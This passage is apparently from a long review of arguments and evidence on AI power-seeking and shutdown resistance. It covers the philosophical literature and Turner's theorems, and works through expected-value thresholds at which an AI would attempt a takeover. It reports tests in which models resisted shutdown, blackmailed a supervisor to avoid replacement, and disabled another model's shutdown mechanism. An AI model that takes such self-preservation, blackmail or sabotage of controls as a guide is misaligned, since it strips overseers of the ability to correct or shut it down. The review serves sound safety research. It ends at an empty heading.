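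Money helps with nearly everything people want, and most people try to earn some, so the first two claims hold for money. But few people rob banks. Thorstad writes that he wouldn't rob one even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and he thinks this is partly because most people don't find the idea attractive.

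Agents usually have several goals. Power might help with each of them, but an agent could still refuse to gain it for one goal in a way that would ruin the others. Bostrom's 2012 definition of instrumental convergence moves directly from the usefulness of power to power-seeking with the word "implying". Several later writers, including Bales and colleagues, define instrumental convergence only as the claim that power is useful. That claim is easy to accept, but accepting it doesn't commit anyone to a prediction about what a machine will do.

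### When a takeover would be worth attempting

Suppose an AI system's only goal is to prove a certain theorem by the end of the year. If it works normally, it has a 0.90 chance of succeeding. If it first took control of the world, it could use every computer, and its chance would rise to 0.99. But if it tried to take control and failed, people would shut it down and its chance would be 0.

Power is useful to this system, since 0.99 is more than 0.90. But a takeover attempt might fail. If it works with probability p, the attempt gives the system a 0.99 × p chance of proving the theorem. That is better than 0.90 only if p is more than 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 91 per cent. A system that thought it had an 85 per cent chance of succeeding would leave people in charge, even though it cared nothing for them.

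Now suppose the system also dislikes disempowering people, and counts a successful takeover as a loss of 0.05, where proving the theorem is worth 1. A successful takeover is then worth 0.94 overall, and is worth attempting only if p, the chance that it succeeds, is above about 96 per cent. If the loss is 0.10, a successful takeover is worth 0.89, which is less than the 0.90 the system can expect without one. It would then never attempt a takeover, even if it were certain to succeed. These are dreadful values, because the system cares ten times as much about one theorem as about the freedom of all humanity. They are still good enough to keep people safe in this example, because power adds so little to the system's chance of proving the theorem.

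A much harder theorem would remove this protection. If ordinary work gave only a 0.10 chance, a system with no scruples would attempt a takeover whenever p was above about 10 per cent, and one that counted a loss of 0.10 would do so above about 11 per cent. A milder penalty for failure also lowers the threshold. In the original case, if the system still had a 0.80 chance after a failed attempt, perhaps because nobody noticed, it would try whenever p was above about 53 per cent if it had no scruples. For the same reason, a system might quietly take some extra computing time but never attempt a takeover. It loses little if it fails to get the computing time, so trying to take it is only limited evidence that the system would attempt a takeover.

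### Power as a wider choice of outcomes

Thorstad made similar objections in an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Partly in reply, the philosopher Christian Tarsney wrote *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) to work out what is right in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. Alexander Turner and colleagues had already proved theorems about this for reinforcement learning, but Tarsney wanted to assume less about the agent's goals and surroundings.

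Tarsney imagines an agent moving through a decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some forks, the branch is random at others, and every path ends in a final outcome. Each plan the agent could follow gives it a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. An agent has more power in one position than in another if the first gives it a wider range of lotteries to choose from. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, and he represents our ignorance of its goals by picking its utility function at random. He treats all outcomes alike before the draw and gives every kind of utility function some chance of being picked, except those that are indifferent to everything.

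If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first, though not certain to, because the extra lotteries may be no use to it. If the wider range extends the narrower one in every direction, as more money or computing capacity might, a random agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival fits this pattern fairly well, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing. Information fits too, since an agent that learns something for free can always ignore it.

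But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what a random agent will choose. Suppose a holiday company is going to send you to one of four towns. You can either cross one town off and have the company pick at random from the other three, with equal chances, or choose one town to have a probability of 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. If you would enjoy any town but one, the first option is better, because it guarantees a good holiday while the second gives you a 5/6 chance. If you would enjoy only Venice, the second is better, because it gives you a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Which option gives you more useful power therefore depends on what you want.

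The theorem-proving system also can't simply choose to have power; it has to choose between a 0.90 chance and a gamble. Tarsney shows that an agent facing such a gamble will accept a small enough risk to reach a position that is more powerful in every direction. For the system without scruples, "small enough" means a risk of failure below about 9 per cent. His result guarantees that such an agent has a threshold, but finding it requires knowing the agent's goals and its alternatives. He doesn't estimate how likely an agent would be to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would leave it much worse off, and leaves that to future research.

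The ranking problem matters much less for an agent that could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position could be better for an agent of the kind he describes, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. He therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of getting that much power, unless they can already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to try. The prediction is much weaker if future AI systems face many rivals, as powerful people do now, because seeking power would then be risky and would rule out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life.

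This supports Goal Realization and a limited form of Goal Pursuit, but not the catastrophic version. Power in Tarsney's sense doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. He describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so meek that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. They would have to compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and stopped deferring to each other. Tarsney also doesn't claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals.

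### Having power and going after it

In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow also supposes that a superintelligent agent, which he calls Sia, has random desires, but he is more sceptical than Tarsney. He writes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would delay the milk.

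Gallow proves that in any single choice between two actions, Sia's random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. This seems to conflict with Tarsney's results because Tarsney lets different routes lead to the same outcome, while Gallow counts the route as part of the outcome. For Gallow, calculating pi after wiping out humanity is a different outcome from calculating pi without doing so, and Sia may care which happens. On this definition, one position rarely offers every outcome that another does plus others, so Tarsney's strongest result rarely applies.

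If we know nothing about Sia's desires, Gallow is right that we can't assume it is indifferent to how it gets its digits. His approach fits less well if developers reward a machine only for results. Such a machine may well care about getting the digits but not about how it gets them, and then it is more likely to want extra power.

Gallow finds that even with random desires, Sia would tend to prefer actions that leave less to chance. This doesn't support Bostrom's claim about self-improvement, since Sia can't easily predict what it will choose once it is cleverer. Sia would also tend to keep its present desires. Suppose that if it keeps them, it can later choose between two prizes, but if it changes them, it will certainly take the first. Since Sia may care whether its desires have changed, there are three possible outcomes, and two of them involve keeping its desires. If each outcome is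 equally likely to be its favourite, Sia will keep its desires two times out of three. Gallow regards the tendency to preserve desires as the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Sia would also lean towards actions that lead to more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait and choose from four others, and each of the five is equally likely to be its favourite, it will take today's only one time in five. Gallow shows that this tendency differs from a preference for survival and can even favour risking death. Suppose Sia can either stop in safety or play Russian roulette, and gets the same choice again each time it survives. Playing leads to more choices, so the tendency favours playing.

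Gallow adds that one action can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. If you ask him for a number between one and a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't pick either. Similarly, a system could have a small tendency towards actions that harm humanity and still be very unlikely to take them. He concludes that the tendencies he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

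That is a good objection to calling catastrophe the default outcome, but it doesn't show that random desires are safe. Gallow also shows that an agent with random desires, choosing among three actions, will take any given one at least a quarter of the time. If one of the three were a takeover, that would be worrying. With ten actions the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.2 per cent, and nobody knows how many actions we should count. Gallow thinks we need research into which desires AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

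### More resources than what?

Nathaniel Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that an action helps an agent achieve a goal only if it makes the goal more likely than some alternative action would. Suppose an academic will probably publish regularly and so has about a 91 per cent chance of getting a permanent post. Publishing occasionally would give him a 75 per cent chance, and never publishing would give him 0.1 per cent. Whether occasional publishing helps him depends entirely on the alternative. It helps compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

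Sharadin invents a man called Brett to show why this matters. Almost whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to eat people rather than eat poison. That doesn't make him dangerous, because he will probably never have to choose between the two. In the same way, nearly any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none. But this is dangerous only if those are its only options, and Sharadin suggests we could prevent that by giving every agent a basic income.

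Sharadin rejects the dangerous claim that nearly any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, a dollar will do as well as a million. If he wants to be middle-class, the million would be a hindrance.

Gum is an easy case, and Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals such as calculating pi. Sharadin replies that we have no reason to think most superintelligent agents would have open-ended goals. Even if they did, having vast resources is different from trying to get them. An attempt to get vast resources is harder than a modest one and can fail in more damaging ways.

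He is right to insist on the comparison, since the theorem-proving system left people alone only because its alternative was a 0.90 chance. But his point about failed attempts is reassuring only while failure is fairly likely or would do the system real harm. A basic income wouldn't satisfy a machine that could always use more computers to calculate pi.

### What the defenders can reply

Defenders don't have to show that most agents would seek power over humanity. Thorstad's third claim is about "a wide range" of agents, but in the version of the argument that Thorstad quotes, Carlsmith claims only that "some" misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. Banks need vaults even though most people would never rob one. If developers trained 5,000 systems independently, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of lacking scruples, the chance that at least one lacked them would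 be more than 99 per cent. Tarsney likewise thinks a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is enough to worry about.

This reply depends on the goals step, because someone has to show that training will sometimes produce a system with so little concern for people. The 1-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration. Copies of the same model aren't independent, so a thousand copies may all have scruples or all lack them. One unscrupulous system is enough for catastrophe only if it can beat both people and other machines, which is a question about control.

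A second reply is that many goals can never be fully satisfied. Suppose the system wants to prove as many theorems as possible and values each one equally. If it would prove 1,000 by ordinary means and a billion after a takeover, it should attempt the takeover at any chance of success above one in a million, provided it has nothing else to lose. The extra theorems could then outweigh even a strong dislike of disempowering people, which Thorstad calls rapid swamping. Arbital's page on instrumental convergence extends the idea to a superintelligence that only wants to keep a single button pressed, alongside the more familiar makers of paperclips and diamonds. There is always a little more the system could do to keep the button pressed, as there was for Bostrom's 32 paperclips.

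The second reply depends even more on the goals step, because it assumes goals that are open-ended, where each addition keeps its value as the total grows. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a machine with a jumble of goals needs only one that is open-ended. But the jumble could also include scruples, like those that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who doubt that we can rely on aligning AI with human values, treat the danger of AI systems forming goals that conflict with ours as a separate challenge from instrumental convergence. That is sensible, since convergence alone doesn't rule out that a machine's other goals will hold it back.

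The third reply is that better machines will have a better chance of success. A system that leaves people in charge this year because it has only an 85 per cent chance of winning could attack next year, when its chance is 95 per cent, even if its goals have not changed. Bostrom warned in 2012 that a machine built to calculate pi might cooperate for as long as that served its goal, but that its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn" once it expected to calculate more of pi by destroying humanity. If so, we can learn little about a machine's scruples from its good behaviour while it is weak.

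Gallow rejects a similar argument, that gaining power costs a superintelligence less. He says a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know that its costs will fall unless we know its desires. That is true of costs, but an agent's chance of winning depends on its abilities and its opponents. A better objection is that greater capability also helps a machine succeed by ordinary means. If the theorem-proving system's chance of succeeding that way rises from 0.90 to 0.98, the chance of success at which a takeover becomes worthwhile rises from about 91 to 99 per cent. Whether a more capable machine is more inclined to attempt a takeover therefore depends on whether its chance of winning rises faster than its chance of succeeding by ordinary means.

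Of the three replies, this one needs the weakest version of the goals step, since even a machine with a modest goal might attempt a takeover if it were nearly certain to succeed. But it still assumes that the machine has weak scruples or a great deal to gain. A system that can prove its theorem with probability 0.90, and counts disempowering people as a loss of 0.10, would have no reason to take over however capable it became, because doing so could raise its chance of success by at most 0.10.

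## What the mathematical theorems on power-seeking prove

Whether a system would gain by taking power depends on its goals, and nobody knows what goals future machines will have. Some researchers therefore consider many goals at once and count how many favour power. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021). Despite its title, the paper's theorems prove something narrower than the power step in the standard argument.

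### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues use the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. If the model describes a warehouse robot, a state is a situation the robot can be in, and an action takes it from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number, which the robot collects for each step it spends there. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest discounted total. The theorems concern only optimal policies, so the robot they describe knows exactly how its world works and never makes a mistake.

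Suppose someone is about to switch the robot off for good. If it stays on instead, it can settle permanently into one of three jobs: sorting parcels, sweeping the floor or guarding the door. Which choice is optimal depends on the reward function, but Turner and colleagues wanted a measure of power that didn't depend on any particular goal. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and calculate it like this:

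Power(s) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of (V(s) − R(s))

Here s is the robot's present state and γ (gamma) is the discount rate. V(s) is the most reward the robot can get from now on under a given reward function, so it measures how well the robot could achieve the goal that function represents. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the present state, because the robot can no longer change it. It then averages the result over many reward functions. The fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient and counts more of its future rewards. A reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ ÷ (1 − γ), and the fraction is the inverse of this, so multiplying by it gives 1.

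Let γ be 0.9, and let each state's reward be equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the robot is off, it stays in one state, whose reward averages 0.5, so its discounted total averages 5. Subtracting 0.5 for the present step leaves 4.5, and multiplying by the fraction at the front, 1/9, gives a power of 0.5.

If the robot is on and can still choose a job, it will choose the best of the three. The highest of three random numbers between 0 and 1 is 0.75 on average. The robot's expected reward is therefore 0.5 for the present step plus 9 × 0.75 for later steps, or 7.25 in total. Subtracting 0.5 and dividing by 9 gives a power of 0.75. By this measure, the robot has more power when it is on than when it is off.

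A move towards more power isn't always the best move. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another leads to one with a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the second action is still twice as likely to be optimal, because for most goals the more powerful position is a detour. They therefore needed a separate argument about what optimal agents do.

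### Shuffling the rewards

The robot has four possible final outcomes: being off and the three jobs. If each is equally likely to have the highest reward, staying on is optimal in three out of four cases. This assumes the robot is patient. A robot with a discount rate of 0 would care only about its next state, and would be as likely to prefer being off as staying on.

The theorems don't need the "equally likely" assumption, which is a strong one to make about goals. Swapping two rewards turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. For example, if being off earns 10, sorting 5, sweeping 3 and guarding 0, swapping the rewards for being off and sorting makes the robot prefer to stay on and sort. The same swap turns each arrangement of these four numbers that favours shutdown into a different one that favours staying on. At least as many arrangements must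 therefore favour staying on as favour shutdown, which is all Turner and colleagues mean by "most".

The majority is larger in this example, where 18 of the 24 ways to arrange the four numbers put the 10 on a job and 6 put it on being off. The 2021 paper proved only the weaker result that shutdown can't be favored by a majority of the arrangements.

The general theorem applies when one set of options contains a copy of another, meaning we can relabel the states so that everything possible in the smaller set is also possible in the larger. Shutdown meets this condition because it is a single state that an agent can't leave, so any other state where the agent could stay forever is a copy of it. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising their average reward over an unlimited future tend to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, being caught by a ghost leads to one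 "game over" screen, while escaping leaves thousands of outcomes open. Escaping is optimal for most reward functions, even though most have nothing to do with Pac-Man's usual score.

### Staying on is not taking over

Thorstad (2026) accepts these proofs but denies that they support the claim the standard argument needs, that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks this matters later in the argument, where it would explain why people couldn't switch off a system that was already trying to disempower them. Among the six steps, the theorem is more relevant to the step about correction than to the step about power.

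Suppose that, for the warehouse robot, guarding the door means locking everyone out, and the other two jobs are harmless. Staying on is then best in three of the four cases, but locking people out is best in only one. Turner and colleagues' shutdown result is an instance of a more general one, that patient optimal agents tend not to end up permanently in any one particular state. The same reasoning also counts against any single harmful outcome. To predict harm, we would need to know how many of the outcomes that require staying on are harmful, which the theorem doesn't establish.

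Turner and colleagues tried to close this gap by conjecturing that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". Thorstad considers two ways to support this. The first is that an agent might take resources to keep its options open and to stop people from closing them. But he cites Gallow's point that disempowering people could itself close options, since there would be fewer agents to deal with. The second is that the agent seeks power by definition. But power in the formula only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and the goal could be to help humanity or save the whales.

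Defenders can reply that the theorem covers much more than shutdown. If running a power station would let a machine do everything it could do before and more, most reward functions would favour running it. But this holds only if taking over the station closes off nothing of value, such as the cooperation of the people who used to run it. The 2021 paper also acknowledges that it does not yet have a formal account of if, when or why seeking power in its sense disempowers anyone else. So Thorstad is right that the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering people is a conjecture.

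### Dreamland

Thorstad also argues that if the danger came from the number of states a machine can reach, engineers could easily remove it. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a network of states in which the machine does harmless things such as counting sheep. It can move freely between these states but can never leave them.

Suppose Dreamland has ten states and the robot still has its three jobs outside. If each of these 13 options is equally likely to be best, the robot will enter Dreamland in 10 of 13 cases, or about 77 per cent. Most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland, which is in effect a shutdown.

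Defenders could accept this conclusion, in which case Dreamland solves the problem. Or they could say that the trick would fail on a sophisticated machine, because it would hardly care which sheep it was counting. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer. But if ten similar states should count as one, the result depends on which differences the machine cares about, so we could no longer conclude that it would probably avoid shutdown just because shutdown is a single state.

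A better reply is that a machine could probably do outside Dreamland whatever it could do inside. If the robot can also count sheep in the warehouse, it has ten sheep-counting states there as well as its three jobs, so staying outside is best in 13 of 23 cases, or about 57 per cent. Sealing a region off only removes options, so Dreamland can have more options than the outside world only if it offers something the outside world lacks.

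This restores a slim majority for staying out. The share of cases in which the same robot avoids being shut down or sealed away has gone from 75 to 23 to 57 per cent, only because we changed which outcomes we listed. Tarsney therefore tried to assume less about an agent's goals and surroundings, since instrumental convergence is supposed to hold for a wide range of both.

### Goals nobody would have had

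Finally, Thorstad objects that we can learn little about any actual agent from facts about shuffled reward functions. If the warehouse company gives the robot a reward of 10 for being off when someone asks, and less for everything else, an optimal robot will switch off when asked. The 18 arrangements that favour staying on don't affect what it does, because it doesn't have those goals.

Turner and colleagues might answer that the robot could easily have had one of them. Thorstad doubts this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but his values aren't just luck. He could also blackmail or murder her, so most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal. Adding more possible crimes makes that majority larger without making him any more likely to commit one. He thinks the same is true of a machine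 that can learn values and that people train reasonably well, if imperfectly.

The 2021 paper had partly anticipated this. It noted that some arrangements might be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though avoiding all the bad ones may be hard. In his earlier paper on the theorems, Thorstad called the theorems' approach "designer neutrality". He argued that a theorem that assumes nothing about designers can show at most that designers should use some judgement.

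That seems right, but Thorstad's own case depends on how well training instils values, and experiments such as those on emergent misalignment suggest that training can go badly wrong. The count can't settle the matter for either side. Two later papers tried to bring the mathematics closer to the systems people actually train.

### Agents that make mistakes

The 2021 theorems are about optimal systems, and no real system is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that optimality isn't essential. The result depends instead on whether changing a system's settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another, a property Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability.

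One of their examples is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and lets Pac-Man die only if the number is 1. Five of its six settings keep Pac-Man alive, even though it doesn't maximise anything. A procedure that always chooses death, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

They also proved a stronger bound. Suppose that for every setting that leads to shutdown, we can find n rearrangements that lead to staying on, and that the resulting settings are all different. Then at least n times as many settings lead to staying on as to shutdown. In the warehouse, we can swap the reward for being off with the reward for any of the three jobs, so n is 3. That gives the 18 to 6 majority that the earlier theorem couldn't guarantee.

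Turner and Tadepalli think better training methods will make systems more retargetable. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player collects keys and swords in a temple. DQN, a learning program from 2015, never found its way out of the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it fetch a sword from another room. A program that explores further can learn to fetch the sword if the sword is worth more than the key. Most things a player can do in the game require leaving the first room, so a program that can learn to do any of them will leave under most reward functions. Similarly, they wrote that the agents of 2022 couldn't learn anything as complicated as staying switched on against their designers' wishes, and so weren't dangerous.

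This theorem comes closest to connecting capability with power-seeking. A more capable system can reach more outcomes, and many of those may require power. The connection is real, but it depends on counting settings, and developers don't choose settings at random. Most positions of a steering wheel would put a car in the ditch, and a car that steers well would get there more reliably, but we don't expect good steering to cause accidents because drivers choose where to point the wheel.

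But unlike drivers, who can see the road, developers often can't tell what a reward will teach. If they regularly choose rewards whose effects they don't understand, their choices may be closer to random than they would like. How close depends on the details of training, which the theorem doesn't cover. Turner and Tadepalli list cases in which their results are irrelevant or no cause for concern, including systems that aren't retargetable and systems whose goals match human interests.

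### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar, both at the AI company DeepMind, addressed training directly. They agreed that training shapes an agent's goals, so those goals aren't a random selection from all possible goals. They therefore considered only the goals that fit everything the agent did in training.

They illustrate this with a case of goal misgeneralisation from CoinRun, a game in which the player has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and ran to the end. Training had not determined whether the program would pursue the coin or the end of the level.

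Krakovna and Kramar's proof uses this freedom. Suppose an agent enters a situation unlike anything in its training, where it can either shut down or carry on. Training never gave it a reward for any of the states it can reach from there, so we can shuffle the rewards for those states and the resulting goals will fit the training equally well. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once but can return to some of the other states repeatedly. If there are n of these states and the agent is patient enough, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training favour avoiding shutdown. This fraction is 3/4 with three such states, as in the warehouse, and 99 per cent with 99.

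This improves on the earlier theorems because it applies even to an agent that behaved perfectly throughout its training. It also partly answers Thorstad, since good training in familiar situations doesn't guarantee good goals in new ones. But to get from "most goals that fit" to "the agent will probably avoid shutdown", Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks at random among the goals that fit. An agent that has learned to accept correction in many familiar situations may well accept it in a new one. The counting argument about trained goals has the same weakness.

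Krakovna and Kramar also assume that shutdown never came up in training. If developers had often switched the agent off and rewarded it for cooperating, we couldn't shuffle the reward for shutdown without contradicting the training, and the proof would fail. They list their assumptions and call for research into how likely the assumptions are to hold.

### Turner's later view

Turner has since sharply criticized his own early work. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Markov decision processes), a post where he had presented the theorems to other safety researchers. He called the post beautiful, "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", and warned that it could harm readers' intuitions.

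He complained that the post gave a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of what reward functions do. In the 2021 theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal. In actual training, reward is a signal that adjusts the system's parameters, and the resulting system may pursue something else or nothing in particular. For example, a child whose parents praise neat handwriting may come to like neatness, or may just write neatly out of habit. The child need not be trying to get praise in either case, so an optimal policy for maximising praise would be a poor guide to what the child does next.

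In the note, Turner is less dismissive of his work with Tadepalli, which he says moved away from optimal policies and treated reward more realistically. In that work, rewards only have to influence what the trained system does, so the mathematics can still apply even if the system never aims at reward. Turner later criticised the wider case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI in the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024).

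The theorems still hold, even though Turner changed his mind. They prove that in a finite world, a sufficiently patient optimal agent has a reason to avoid a dead end like shutdown if it could settle somewhere else instead. This is true for at least half the ways of arranging any set of rewards across the world's possible states. The later papers show that some imperfect agents have the same tendency, and that good behaviour in training needn't remove it. These results are a good answer to critics who say that only an evolved instinct could make a machine avoid being switched off. Russell used his coffee robot to make the same point about a single goal, and the theorems extend it to a great many.

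None of the papers proves that any machine will try to disempower people, and the 2021 paper says that it does not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. A figure such as 3/4 or 99 per cent is a share of possible goals. It becomes a probability about a real system only if training makes all those goals equally likely, and nobody has shown that it does.

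## What models have done in tests and in real incidents

To find out how often actual AI systems seek power or resist shutdown, researchers have to give them the opportunity and watch what they do, because they can't work this out from a theorem about possible goals.

In 2023, Hadshar judged the empirical evidence of power-seeking to be weak. She found some demonstrations in toy environments but no convincing case in the real world. In a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, larger language models expressed a desire to gain power and avoid shutdown more often than smaller ones did. Hadshar argued that the models might only be imitating what people write, and that expressing a wish for power is different from trying to get it. She suggested that the models of the time might not be goal-directed enough to seek power. Researchers have since tested much more capable models, and in July 2026 some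 of OpenAI's agents attacked a real company.

### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The best-known experiment on shutdown comes from Palisade Research, which looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues had 13 models solve a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they told each model that using the command again would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

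Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He is more interested in what happened when Schlatter and colleagues told the models to allow the shutdown. Resistance fell to 2 per cent in o3 and disappeared in GPT-5, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 per cent of the time. Its rate fell only to 67 per cent when it was also told to shut down even if this interfered with its task, but to 2 per cent when it was told that this instruction took priority over any other.

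In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind tested a rival explanation. They suspected that the instructions to finish the problems and to accept shutdown conflicted, and that it was unclear which took priority. They rebuilt the experiment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and applied a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if its very next action would shut it down. Trying to hand in its answers early, for example, counted as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times.

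| What the researchers told the model | Complied |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the message arrived | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and they will wipe it and install a newer model | 100% |
| To shut down once it has handed in its answers | 100% |

The last three versions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, with 500 attempts each.

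The models complied every time when they expected the researchers to wipe them, and every time when they had already finished the maths. A survival drive should have been strongest in the first case and still present in the second. The results fit Russell's coffee robot much better, since it has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. In 89 per cent of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite a warning, it raised the possibility that the message was part of the challenge. A member of the team compared it to someone in an escape room who hears that picking up the key will end the game, and who may well take this for another puzzle.

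Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the experiment was stronger evidence of a risk of accidents than of models with their own agenda. They didn't claim that their wording of the instructions would work in every case. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than theirs, even in the DeepMind version of the test.

In the discussion under the post, one of the researchers distinguished two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its current task. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever its task. The researcher thought the narrow kind explained all the results, and worried less about it because developers can tell a model that obeying them comes first. A critic replied that the standard argument needs only the narrow kind, because if every new copy of a model independently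 concludes that staying on would help with its task, all the copies will resist shutdown, even though none has inherited a goal from the others.

The critic is right about the argument. Omohundro's chess robot and Russell's coffee robot reason in the narrow way, and neither has a survival drive. But those robots have only one goal, while the models in the test also gave weight to instructions and nearly always followed clear ones. The critic expects training on longer tasks to make models put the goal ahead of instructions. That may happen, but a short maths test can't show it. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the outcome, so the experiment is little evidence of whether a model would resist shutdown to keep doing something catastrophic.

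### Blackmail by email

Thorstad recounts Anthropic's best-known test, in which researchers gave Claude 4 access to invented company emails. Claude could work out from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

In *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models in similar scenarios. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) gives the blackmail rates as 79 to 96 per cent, apparently for the models that blackmailed most often. Models often disobeyed direct orders not to cause harm. They also blackmailed more often when they treated the situation as real in their written reasoning than when they treated it as a test.

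Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic found that most models still resorted to blackmail when they had no assigned goal and the company in the test said their replacement had the same goals. This looks like better evidence of self-preservation than the maths test. Some models jumped straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". Others argued that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad for it, or they doubted what the company said about the replacement. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from each of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up, but they thought it was probably a mixture.

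The usual objection is that the scenario was contrived. An affair, a deadline and a convenient email leave a model few alternatives to blackmail, and a model trained on many thrillers may just continue the plot. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites a study of ten models in which the blackmail rate fell from 38.73 to 1.21 per cent when the models could instead take their concerns to an independent channel.

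Adjusting a test until a model misbehaves is a reasonable way to show that a safeguard can fail, but it makes it hard to find out why. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Propensity Inference*. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The first versions of their own tests typically produced no bad behaviour, so they adjusted the tests until some appeared, and they note that Lynch and colleagues list similar adjustments. Suppose you toss 100 coins ten times each, pick the one with the most heads, and toss it ten more times on a different table. It will probably land heads less often, but not because of the table. Similarly, if researchers adjust a scenario until a model threatened with shutdown misbehaves, and then remove the threat, they should expect less misbehaviour whether or not the threat caused it.

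*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, had already criticised research on AI scheming more broadly, comparing it with earlier attempts to find language in apes. As Järviniemi and colleagues summarise it, the paper criticised the research as anecdotal and short on clear hypotheses and proper control conditions. The maths test is an example, since its results looked like evidence of a survival drive until someone ran the controls.

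Prompts can also push a model towards the behaviour that researchers are looking for. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind in which scheming and sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing when the prompts didn't stress the importance of the model's goal. The team found that businesses almost never write prompts that do. But Dawn Song, whose team at Berkeley and Santa Cruz studied whether models protect each other, told Fortune that her prompts didn't stress the goal's importance either. In her experiments, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of a model it had a friendly history with in 99.7 per cent of trials.

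That result is hard to dismiss as an effect of pressure, but it fits instrumental convergence poorly, because saving another model doesn't obviously help Gemini with its own task. It may instead be an example of Drexler's contingent agency, in which a model imitates loyalty described in its training data. Either way, people would lose some control over the other model.

### Servers, budgets and stop requests

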